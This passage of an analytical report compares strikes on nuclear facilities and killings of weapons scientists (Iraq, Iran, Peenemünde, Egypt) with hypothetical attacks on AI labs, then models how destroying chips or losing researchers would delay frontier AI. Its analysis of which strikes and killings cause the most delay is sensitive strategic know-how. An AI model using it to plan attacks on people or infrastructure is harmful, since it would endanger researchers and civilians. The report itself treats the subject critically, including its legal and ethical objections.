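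Fuhrmann and Kreps say the attackers benefited in both cases because the target had concentrated its facilities in one place. Strikes sometimes also made foreign suppliers less willing to help, as when France refused to assist Iraq after 1981. They thought neither factor would apply to Iran, which had spread out its facilities, relied less on foreign help and had the "human capital to rebuild" in relatively short order. Seventeen months after the first strikes, Iran has not visibly rebuilt, but nobody knows whether it has tried as hard as it could.

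The study also found that attacks caused the most delay when the target was still far from a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that know-how explains this. A state that has mastered the technology can restore what it lost faster than one that has only begun research, and it has more people with an interest in continuing. By this reasoning, a frontier lab should recover faster than a newcomer that lost the same number of chips.

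Sixteen cases are too few to separate the many influences on each program. States also choose their targets, and they may attack only when they expect to succeed or feel especially threatened. Because all sixteen attacks were on facilities, the study cannot show whether losing the scientists instead would have delayed the programs more.

### Centrifuges and chips

Iran's surviving staff included people who could build centrifuges, so they could in time replace the lost equipment. AI researchers cannot make chips, and even companies that design their own chips pay specialised manufacturers to produce them. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. After an attack on data centers, the researchers would still know how to use replacement chips well, but they could do little to get them sooner.

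An AI lab would still find it easier to buy replacements than a nuclear program would. Enrichment plants and fissile material are scarce, and treaties, inspectors and export controls restrict who can have them. Iraq had to hide its purchases, and Iran had to make its own centrifuges. AI chips are made by the million and sold to ordinary customers. But few factories make them, so a lab that needed many at once might have to wait behind other customers.

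A lab that could not get many chips would also be worse off than a state with a surviving stock of uranium. Iran might finish a weapon with a small number of centrifuges, because large plants have already done most of the enrichment. Saved weights would not give a lab a comparable head start on a better model.

The chip makers' governments could also decide who gets replacement chips. After the Osirak reactor was bombed, Iraq could not make France rebuild it. An American lab could probably rely on its government to help it buy chips, whereas export controls already restrict what Chinese labs can buy. The same damage could therefore set a Chinese lab back for longer, even if its researchers were just as good, unless China's own factories could supply the chips it couldn't import.

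## Attacks on weapons scientists and what they achieved

Bombing a program's facilities usually leaves most of its staff alive, so some governments have also attacked the staff. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark call this scientist targeting. Their definition covers capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they report nearly 100 instances between 1944 and 2025. At least four countries (the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union) targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programs.

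There were fewer deaths than instances of targeting, which include captures and threats. The earliest cases date from the end of the Second World War, when Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists and use their expertise. Capturing a scientist weakens one program and may strengthen another, while a threat may achieve nothing if the scientist ignores it, so an average effect across such different acts would mean little. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that targeting scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make a country want nuclear weapons more.

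Killings of nuclear scientists seem to have been rare during the Cold War. In *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein could not recall any. He knew of one possible case, the death of the head of Iraq's nuclear program in Paris in 1980, only from a colleague's article. Any count is uncertain, because many threats never become public and some suspicious deaths may have had innocent causes.

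Attackers also tend to target the programs that worry them most, which are often the ones closest to success. If those programs later do well, it may be because they were already strong, and the attacks may still have slowed them down.

### The raid on Peenemünde

On the night of August 17, 1943, British aircraft bombed Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, where the German army was developing the V-2, the first large ballistic missile. The raid, which took place shortly before Jordan and Whitlark's data begin, was an early attempt to destroy a program's staff and equipment together. According to a history of the rocket team that Defense Media Network quotes, one of the main objectives was to kill or incapacitate as many scientific and technical staff as possible.

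The raid killed only two important members of the team, the engine specialist Walter Thiel and a chief engineer. The University of Florida's *Operation Hydra* puts the German dead at about 180, based on a count of memorial plaques in the local cemetery. Several hundred foreign labourers also died, many in a camp for forced workers that the bombs hit by mistake. The dead included 18 concentration camp inmates, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde*.

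Defense Media Network puts the delay to full production at about six weeks. The officer who led the raid claimed six months, in an account that The National Archives in London reproduces. His estimate deserves less trust because he also believed that the raid had killed 250 scientific workers, more than the total number of German deaths the plaques suggest.

Even Thiel's death came too late to stop the V-2, which had first flown successfully ten months earlier with the engine he had developed. The raid had more effect on where the Germans built the missile. Within days they decided to move production underground, where thousands of concentration camp prisoners later died. Germany fired its first V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944. After the war the United States recruited more than a hundred of the surviving engineers for its own rocket program, and so gained far more of the team's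 know-how than the British raid had destroyed.

### German rocket engineers in Egypt

Jordan and Whitlark list Egypt, Iran and Iraq as the countries whose scientists other states have targeted most often since 1950. The best-known Egyptian cases involved West German engineers, some of them veterans of Peenemünde, whom Egypt hired around 1960 to build rockets that could reach Israel.

In 1962 and 1963 Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, threatened the German engineers working on Egypt's rocket project and their families, and attacked people connected with the project. A businessman who supplied parts disappeared, one attack badly injured an engineer's secretary, and another killed five Egyptian workers. The leading engineers survived. Some of the Germans were frightened, but the project continued with more security.

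The campaign also caused trouble for Israel. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two of Israel's agents for threatening an engineer's daughter. The head of Mossad resigned after a dispute over the campaign with Israel's prime minister, who wanted good relations with West Germany. Over the next two years, West German officials and companies offered many of the engineers well-paid work at home, partly at Israel's urging. Most had left Egypt by the end of 1965. Egypt never developed a reliable guidance system and did not use the rockets in its 1967 war with Israel.

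The job offers look more effective than the threats, because most of the engineers who left did so after the offers. But a threatened engineer will probably accept a less generous offer to go home, and publicity about the threats gave the West German government a reason to help. Egypt was also short of money and good components, so some engineers might have left anyway. Accounts of the campaign rely heavily on the memories of former intelligence officers, who had reputations to defend.

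Egypt was unusually vulnerable because its experts were foreigners who could work elsewhere. Carrigan's finding that successful nuclear programs almost never recruited their scientists abroad suggests that few programs share this weakness. Frontier AI labs share it in a way, because their researchers change employers often and a rival can try to hire them without using threats.

The United States used jobs on a much larger scale after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American officials feared unemployed weapons scientists would sell their expertise to other governments. Their programs therefore supported civilian research and peaceful employment, partly through the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992. This approach leaves the scientists' knowledge intact but gives them a reason not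 to sell it. Nobody can count the scientists who would otherwise have gone abroad, so the programs' effect is as hard to measure as that of the threats in Egypt.

### Isolated killings in Iran, 2007 to 2020

Iran has the longest record of such killings. Several of its scientists died in attacks between 2010 and 2012, and an attack in November 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israeli and Western intelligence agencies regarded as the architect of the country's nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six deaths before June 2025, while Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007, perhaps because they include less certain cases.

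The institute, a research group in Washington that studies nuclear programs, considers these attacks disruptive in the short term but manageable for Iran in the long term. Iran's enrichment of uranium expanded greatly over the period. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Agahi notes, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent, more advanced centrifuges and less international monitoring if other countries did not ease their sanctions. The killing was only one cause, since the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

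Growth in enrichment is also weak evidence about the work Fakhrizadeh was best known for. Enriching uranium and designing a bomb require different specialists, so one can advance while the other stalls. Israel's ambassador to France argued in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025) that Iran would have had a bomb long ago without its repeated setbacks. A French analyst replied in the same article that Iran still had a program and that the killings were "more symbolic than strategic". Both claims are hard to test. American intelligence agencies believe Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, and if they are right, there may have been no race for a bomb that the killings could slow.

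### The killings of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 scientists in less than two weeks and, for the first time, claimed responsibility. The Israeli military described the first nine as "knowledge centers" with decades of experience developing nuclear weapons (IDF, 2025).

The killings that followed in 2026 reached further down the hierarchy. In *Before winding down the war*, Salem and Shalev reported the deaths of the head of SPND, the defence research organisation that Western governments accuse of preserving Iran's weapons expertise, and of another scientist in charge of its research. They also described the funeral of a young nuclear engineer about whom they found little beyond a few research papers. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives and laboratories, "and also the ranks that could replace them".

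| Period | Scientists killed | Who they were | Attacks on facilities at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2020 | Six or ten, depending on the count | Mostly individual scientists, killed months or years apart | Sabotage, but no air strikes |
| June 2025 | At least 14 | Mainly senior weapons specialists | Heavy bombing of nuclear sites |
| From February 2026 | No reliable total | Leaders and junior staff | Further bombing, mostly of other targets |

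The institute has published the most detailed profile of the victims of June 2025. It identified 19 people, but could link only the 11 on the Israeli military's list to the weapons program. The other eight included an antenna specialist, the wife of one of the listed scientists, and an AI expert who may not have been a target.

All eleven listed scientists had some connection to SPND, and six had been senior managers there. At least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, the organised weapons project that Iran officially ended around the end of 2003. Six had expertise in explosives, four in the device that starts a bomb's chain reaction, four in taking measurements during component tests, and at least three in computer simulation. Some had more than one specialty. Their average age was 60, and ten held university posts.

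Those last two facts could support either side of the argument about how much Iran lost. A 60-year-old veteran of Amad had taken part in experiments that younger colleagues could only read about, but he would have retired within a few years and had probably spent decades teaching people who could replace him. More importantly, the profile covers only the dead. How much a program has lost depends on whether the survivors have the same skills, and no public source lists those.

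### The argument that knowledge can be lost

The institute argues that knowledge can be forgotten, lost or suppressed, contrary to the common claim that it can't be destroyed. Iran's weapons work was extremely secret and its leaders feared leaks, so probably only a few people knew the latest developments and how the separate parts were meant to fit together. If those people are dead, their successors will have less information and will face greater personal risk. The institute adds that Israel destroyed a copy of the program's archive, as well as facilities that probably held data and sensitive equipment.

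The institute's president, former weapons inspector David Albright, made the same point in a Reuters article carried by the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026): "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." By know-how he seems to have meant roughly what this report calls tacit knowledge.

The American bomb designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied relied on unwritten judgment, which supports this argument up to a point. However, the designers developed much of that judgment by comparing predictions with real explosions. Iran has never tested a bomb, so its veterans had worked with components and simulations but had never found out whether a complete design worked. Newcomers in other countries apparently succeeded in their first tests, so Iran's remaining specialists probably could too, though perhaps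 more slowly.

### Successors, students and written records

Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in nuclear proliferation, told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down". He said they were less qualified but would eventually do the job with the help of surviving blueprints and new doctoral students. Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, thought the material for a bomb mattered most and the rest was reasonably well known. Arab News carried both comments.

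Iranian officials played down the loss, and one declared that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The institute quotes the president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the eleven had taught, as admitting that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill, though he insisted that others could fill it. His version is more believable, partly because it was less convenient for him.

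The program had also prepared for the loss of people, although for a different reason. In August and September 2003, its leaders met over eight days to plan how to shrink and conceal the Amad Plan without losing the ability to build a weapon. The institute's study quotes minutes of those meetings. One scientist, who died in an attack in June 2025, said that future work must include documenting everything done so far. Another, who died in an attack in 2010, wanted to gather all the records and keep good staff so that the work would not be left unfinished. Their successors may still have what the two men wrote down.

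How much of it survives is uncertain. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Israeli agents took 110,000 documents from the program's archive in 2018. Losing the originals would do little harm if Iran had kept copies, and the institute's reference to a copy destroyed in 2025 suggests that Iran had at least one. Like the records of Fogbank, the documents would also omit any detail whose importance the engineers had not noticed. They are still likely to be better than the records of a project that ended unexpectedly, because the people who wrote them knew that someone might have to restart the work from them.

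Iran had also spread its expertise among several institutions, including, according to Al Majalla, the civilian atomic agency, military research units and a network of university departments. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to secure housing, and universities replaced those who had been teaching. That may have saved lives, but scientists in hiding can't easily train successors, so a program can lose some of the benefit of its surviving scientists by protecting them.

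Al Majalla judges that Israel caused a real loss of expertise, "measured in years", but not the complete break between generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought necessary to uninvent the bomb. The attacks on junior staff in 2026 look like an attempt to get closer to that break. But far less experience is lost when a junior engineer is killed than when a veteran is, and a country with dozens of engineering departments can keep producing graduates.

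### Why nobody can isolate the effect

To measure what the killings achieved, researchers would ideally compare four similar programs: one that lost only scientists, one that lost only facilities, one that lost both and one that lost neither. Waldinger's study of German universities came close to this, but Iran lost scientists and facilities together in June 2025. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* describes massive damage to many nuclear sites over the same days the scientists died.

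The effect of the earlier killings is also hard to isolate, because they overlapped with sanctions and sabotage, including Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. If a project falls behind after losing both its chief engineer and its machines, nobody can say how far it would have got if it had lost only one of them.

American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb suggest an upper limit on the delay caused by killing its scientists. The estimate was three to six months before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards, so it grew by at most nine months, from three to twelve. If the estimates are right and neither the killings nor the bombing sped Iran up, the killings in the June 2025 war added no more than nine months, even if the bombing added nothing. The estimate was the same in May 2026, after the next round of killings.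 But Reuters warned, in a report in the Miami Herald, that the true setback could be longer than the estimates suggest, and gave the loss of leading scientists as one possible reason.

The institute's own assessment from May 2026 is much more pessimistic about Iran's chances. In *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, Vilches Arguello (2026) reports the institute's view that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built a weapon in less than six months, with a high probability of success. The institute now considers success unlikely even within one to two years, because Iran has lost facilities, equipment and people involved in the final stages of the work.

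The two assessments conflict less if one concerns how long an attempt would take and the other whether it would work. A team that can try repeatedly, with the same chance of success each time, should expect to need

expected time = length of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

If an attempt to build a bomb takes a year and has an 80 percent chance of success, the expected time to a working bomb is 15 months. If the loss of experienced people cuts the chance to 25 percent, the expected time rises to four years, although each attempt still takes a year. These percentages are illustrative, and a real team would learn from its failures and might run out of uranium. Even so, killing scientists could delay a working bomb without changing an estimate of how soon Iran could assemble one.

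Losing experts in advanced explosives would matter less if Iran built a simpler bomb. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran's nuclear program, told Salem and Shalev that Iran's uranium and accumulated knowledge would be enough for such a design, which it could theoretically build within one to two years. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) quoted another Iran specialist, Ellie Geranmayeh, as saying that the capability was "largely still there".

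### When a program is most vulnerable

In *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, William Tobey (2012) considers the possible gains from killing scientists "modest at best". The attacker may delay a program and be able to deny responsibility, but will not stop the program. The attacker also risks retaliation, makes a diplomatic settlement less likely and makes secret work harder for inspectors to monitor. Tobey regards such killings as acts of desperation by states that see an existential threat and no military or diplomatic way to deal with it. Israel's 2025 campaign does not fit that description well, because Israel attacked the scientists as part of a military operation and did not try to deny responsibility.

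Wellerstein summarises a common argument that attacks on scientists have little effect because nuclear programs are large and spread responsibility widely. He accepts this for a very advanced program, but thinks a less developed one may be more vulnerable. To illustrate, he imagines Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence dying at different points in the Manhattan Project. In 1941 or early 1942, others could perhaps have replaced them. By July 1945, the work was nearly finished and would have continued without them. But in the summer of 1944, when Los Alamos had to reorganise to rescue its plutonium bomb, he believes their deaths would have delayed the project by many months.

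On this view, a program is most vulnerable partway through, when a few people have learned things nobody else knows but have not yet passed them on or built them into a finished design. That would help explain why Thiel's death made so little difference to the V-2. It also partly agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps, who found that attacks on facilities caused more delay when the target was further from a bomb. However, Wellerstein's case rests on historical judgment and an imagined 1944 without Oppenheimer, which can't be tested.

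He also argues that a program's structure matters more than its size. Jordan and Whitlark point out that thousands of other people may be working in Iran's program. If it has 2,000 specialists, 14 deaths would remove 0.7 percent of them. If five of the 2,000 shared an essential skill, the chance of 14 random deaths including all five would be less than one in a hundred billion. But the Israeli military chose people for their expertise, so it could have done far more damage than that percentage suggests. It could also have done less than it hoped if its information about who knew what was out of date.

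Wellerstein goes further and suggests that removing people is probably worse for a large scientific project than blowing up its factories. Waldinger's results support this for universities. The recent record in Iran neither confirms nor refutes it for weapons programs. Frontier AI differs from both because its researchers can do so little without chips. A frontier lab resembles a finished weapons program in that its working models and recorded recipes would outlast any individual, but it also resembles an unfinished one because its next model always depends partly on things that only a few people have worked out so far.

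### Recruits, retaliation and resolve

The killings may do more to hinder a program by deterring scientists from joining than by removing those who die. During the war of June 2025, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of Iranian scientists that working on nuclear weapons would get them killed, and it offered rewards to informants. The institute thinks any scientist who considers joining a secret project must now fear both an attack and a colleague who might expose the project. Israel's ambassador to France also predicted that people would "think twice".

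There is very little evidence on whether threats deter scientists from weapons work, because those offered secret jobs don't publicly say whether they accepted. Iran International reports that analysts believe some of the surviving scientists have taken roles at SPND. If so, the threats did not deter everyone, but those people were already committed. Younger scientists, who could have a comfortable career in another field, may be easier to deter.

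Some scientists may leave Iran. Davenport, whose report WWBL quotes, warns that scientists may be willing to sell their expertise to states or groups seeking nuclear weapons. If they did, the campaign against Iran's program would help to start another. A program under attack can also gain expertise from abroad. According to Al Majalla, Iranian scientists linked to SPND visited Russian research institutions at least twice in 2024, looking for laser technology that could help check a weapon design without a test explosion. More losses at home would give Iran more reason to seek such help.

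Killing scientists invites attacks on the attacker's own scientists. Two days after the first killings of June 2025, an Iranian missile hit the Weizmann Institute of Science, one of Israel's leading research centers, and wrecked many laboratories, though nobody there died. Many observers saw the strike as revenge for the killings. Iran may have had other reasons, since it also accused the institute of doing military research.

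Governments have long worried about such attacks and have sometimes restricted their own scientists to protect them. During the Manhattan Project, the US Army assigned bodyguards to about half a dozen leading scientists, according to Wellerstein. In 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission learned that nearly two dozen people with high-level clearances had been invited to a physics conference in Copenhagen. It feared that the Soviet Union might kidnap them and considered stopping them from travelling. If states began to target AI researchers, more governments might adopt travel controls like China's.

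It is harder to say whether killings strengthen a government's resolve. Jordan and Whitlark warn that dead scientists may become martyrs and increase support for the program. Iran honours its dead scientists as martyrs, and its parliament responded to Fakhrizadeh's death by expanding enrichment. But Iran's leaders had other reasons for wanting at least the option of a bomb, including the much larger attacks on their country. Egypt's government lost its German engineers and did not find the determination or the money to replace them.

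### Law and ethics

The law of armed conflict allows a state at war to attack members of the enemy's armed forces, but protects civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces can be a lawful target. Most scientists are civilians, so the dispute is largely about whether designing a weapon counts as taking a direct part in hostilities.

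Most lawyers think that civilian scientists who develop weapons are not directly participating in hostilities. A weapon under development harms the enemy only after other people have finished it, built it and decided to use it, so the scientist's contribution is indirect. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* describes an overwhelming consensus among academic experts on this point and calls the broader American position a minority view. Some of the specialists whom the International Committee of the Red Cross consulted in the 2000s questioned whether this held in extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the outcome. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, classes nuclear scientists as civilians unless local sources report that they were directly participating in hostilities.

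Völkerrechtsblog accepts that Fakhrizadeh did his research as a member of the armed forces or a similar formation, but finds no confirmation that the same was true of those killed in 2025. It concludes that deliberately killing them was a war crime. That conclusion could be wrong for some of them, because the institute's profile cites a media report that one of the eleven was a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guard, and another organisation's description of a second as a member of the armed forces. As for the others, working for a defence research body does not by itself make them soldiers. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law, told the Associated Press that outsiders lacked the facts for a definitive conclusion.

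Israel's stated reasons don't fit the legal test very closely. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) quotes the military's justification that the deaths reduced Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. This concerns a weapon Iran might have had in the future, whereas direct participation concerns the current fighting. The political scientist Steven David argued that the men were legitimate targets because they were helping a regime that calls for Israel's elimination develop the means to achieve it. His argument may carry moral weight, but civilians don't lose their legal protection because their government is dangerous.

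Israel and Iran were not openly at war before June 2025, so the earlier killings are even harder to defend legally. Outside armed conflict, human rights law forbids a state to kill someone unless strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Years of research on a possible weapon would hardly count as an imminent threat. AI researchers at a private company whose models mostly serve civilian customers would have an even stronger claim to protection than most of the Iranian scientists, in peace or war.

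The moral objections go beyond legal status. Podvig asked where such a campaign would stop, and whether physics students would be next. In less than a year the campaign had spread from senior weapons specialists to people with little public record, and it had killed many of the scientists' relatives. Anyone who defends the killings as a way to prevent nuclear war has to show that they make it less likely, and evidence of a modest, uncertain delay is weak support for that claim.

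In *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, Hecker and Milani call all threats against scientists morally indefensible, whoever makes them, and note that Iran's own government has also intimidated and imprisoned its scientists. They argue that attacks on scientists damage the free exchange of ideas and make the danger of nuclear war harder to reduce, because reducing it requires international cooperation from the same experts. Any agreement to limit dangerous AI projects would similarly depend on researchers who understand frontier training well enough to tell whether the other side was complying.

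## Models of how long a rebuild would take

There is no real case to measure, so any estimate of how long an AI program would be set back has to come from trends in chip supply and algorithmic efficiency. The result depends on how quickly the program can replace its hardware and how well skilled people can work without that hardware in the meantime.

### A model of attacks on compute

In 2026 an analyst published a quantitative model of how far the destruction of compute would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. The model measures progress in effective compute:

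effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability, each chip provides twice as much effective compute. The analyst chose a level of effective compute for each goal, such as AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and worked out when each country would reach it with and without an attack.

The model uses a forecast of the world's AI compute and an estimate of each country's share. China's share starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the analyst expects its access to foreign chips to shrink. A separate model of software progress then estimates how much this compute improves methods, since researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, the AI agents that help them.

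The scenarios differ in how much of a country's compute the attack destroys, whether the supply of new chips also falls, whether the destruction happens once or continues, and whether the government then pools the remaining compute. Destroying even 90 percent of existing chips once had little effect on the date of superintelligence. Longer delays also required a cut in the supply of new chips. Overall, the analyst estimates a delay of roughly one to five years, and no scenario produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

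That limit of three years depends on the assumption that AI systems will by then be speeding up AI research. Methods would be improving so fast that a lab could soon reach the goal with much less hardware. If research does not accelerate in this way, a late attack would probably cause a longer delay.

The analyst concludes that a delay of a few years is far too short to enforce an indefinite stalemate, so a deterrence regime such as MAIM could not rely on attacks on compute alone.

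### New chips, pooled chips and better methods

The existing stock matters so little because most of the chips a country will have in two years' time do not exist yet. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a country's whole stock grows at that rate, and call its size on the day of the attack 1. If the attack destroys 90 percent and deliveries continue as planned, then after *t* years

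stock = 0.1 + (2.5ᵗ − 1)

The first term is what survived, and the rest is what has arrived since. The country regains its old stock in about eight months. After two years it has 5.35 instead of 6.25, only 14 percent less.

This is too optimistic in at least one respect, because chips need buildings and power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers take about two years to build. The strike model also assumes that the country sticks to its building plans whatever happens. The analyst concedes that investors and insurers would be wary of paying for data centers that might be attacked again, so the government might have to pay instead.

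Pooling helps because the leading lab normally uses only a small part of a country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the strike model, the government can give the leading lab 90 percent of the surviving compute, and the lab stops serving customers and uses all of its compute for research and training.

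Suppose the lab had 10 percent of the country's compute and the attack destroys 80 percent of the total. Its new allocation is

0.9 × 20 percent = 18 percent of the original total

This is nearly twice what it had before. After a loss of 90 percent it would have 9 percent, almost as much as before. In one of the analyst's severe scenarios, pooling cancelled nearly all of the delay, and in some milder ones it left the leading lab with more compute than the lab would have had without an attack.

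The arithmetic treats all chips as interchangeable, but the pooled chips would be of several types and in many places. Although a government could order the pooling in a day, only experienced infrastructure engineers could make the chips work together. OpenAI's engineers had to change their training software just to spread GPT-4.5's training over a few clusters that the company had chosen for the purpose. Delaney mentions distributed training as one way for a country to carry on under attack, which would require the same skills.

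Better methods are the third way to make up for the loss. Researchers still have the improvements they made before the chips were destroyed, and they can look for more with whatever hardware they have left.

In the strike model, the program loses only chips. Its researchers all survive and stay, its files remain intact, and its staff use each remaining chip as skilfully as before. The estimate of one to five years therefore applies to a program whose know-how survives. Losing much of that know-how too would presumably lengthen the delay, but the model can't be used to calculate by how much.

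### What retained know-how is worth in chips

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency give a rough exchange rate between methods and compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

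Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, losing 90 percent of compute is equivalent to losing *t* years of progress in methods, where 6ᵗ = 10:

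*t* = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

A lab that kept all its know-how but only a tenth of its chips could train about as good a model as it could have trained 1.3 years earlier with the full set. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb, that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years.

On these figures, a lab that kept its chips but fell back on two-year-old methods would need 6² = 36 times as much compute to train the same model. That would slow training as much as losing about 97 percent of its chips.

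Both results are sensitive to the rate. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a later estimate of threefold a year for language models, but argues that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

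| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Progress equivalent to losing 90 percent of compute | Extra compute needed after losing two years of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years | 2.8-fold |
| Earlier estimate cited by MIRI, language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 36-fold |
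| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 10 months | 256-fold |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60-fold | 7 months | 3,600-fold |

The highest figures depend heavily on a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do, which made their successors look very efficient. Ho and colleagues are also far from certain of their figure. Their three families of models gave rates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

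Even a good estimate for 2025 may be out of date. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the loss, so methods alone could have sped up less.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

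An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them could complete that number of operations in about a month. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A lab left with 7 percent of such a data center could still complete the final training run for most of this year's Claude models, provided it knew how. That would leave no computing power for experiments or customers during that month.

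Anthropic nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. There is no contradiction if labs find better methods largely by running experiments on many chips.

### Why this is not a forecast

The figure of 1.3 years compares a lab's chips and its methods at a single moment, and leaves out what happens to the methods afterwards. Labs achieved sixfold yearly improvements while their compute was growing rapidly, and a lab that had just lost most of its chips could not expect to keep up that pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat progress in methods as a result of investment in compute, so in their model a slowdown in compute also slows progress in methods.

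If a surviving team made no progress for 18 months while its rivals improved at the usual rate, their methods would become more efficient than its own by a factor of

6^1.5 ≈ 15

In that case, even after restoring all of its chips, the program would need 15 times as much compute as a rival to train the same model. It could quickly close part of that gap by reading published research or hiring from other labs, but rivals would probably have kept their best methods secret.

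The conversion also assumes that a method is equally valuable at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or even harm in small training runs and pay off only in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives figures for the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Compared with the design it replaced, it saved about 6-fold on compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold in runs of 10¹⁷. A lab forced to shrink its runs from the larger size to the smaller would have lost, in terms of the old design,

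(28 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 470

times its effective compute, even though its physical compute had fallen only 100-fold. Those runs were tiny by today's standards. If frontier methods behave similarly, though, a lab with few chips would get less from its retained know-how than the simple conversion implies.

The 36-fold penalty for losing two years of methods, by contrast, is probably too high. To lose them completely, a lab would have to lose its people, code and data, and the rest of the field would have to have published nothing useful. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public datasets and recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design and training settings had cut it 3.7-fold. If frontier labs have gained from data in similar proportion, a backup of the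 data would preserve much of the improvement even if everyone who had assembled it were gone, but the lab could no longer build new datasets as well as before.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one can make up for having less of the other. A farmer can dig a ditch with ten workers and spades or with one worker and an excavator. Complements, such as lorries and drivers, are useful only together, so a haulage firm with one lorry gains little from a tenth driver. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, a firm can use them only in fixed proportions.

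Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how each lab's compute per employee changed as the price of compute fell relative to salaries. If labs respond to cheaper compute by using far more of it per person, compute and researchers are substitutes.

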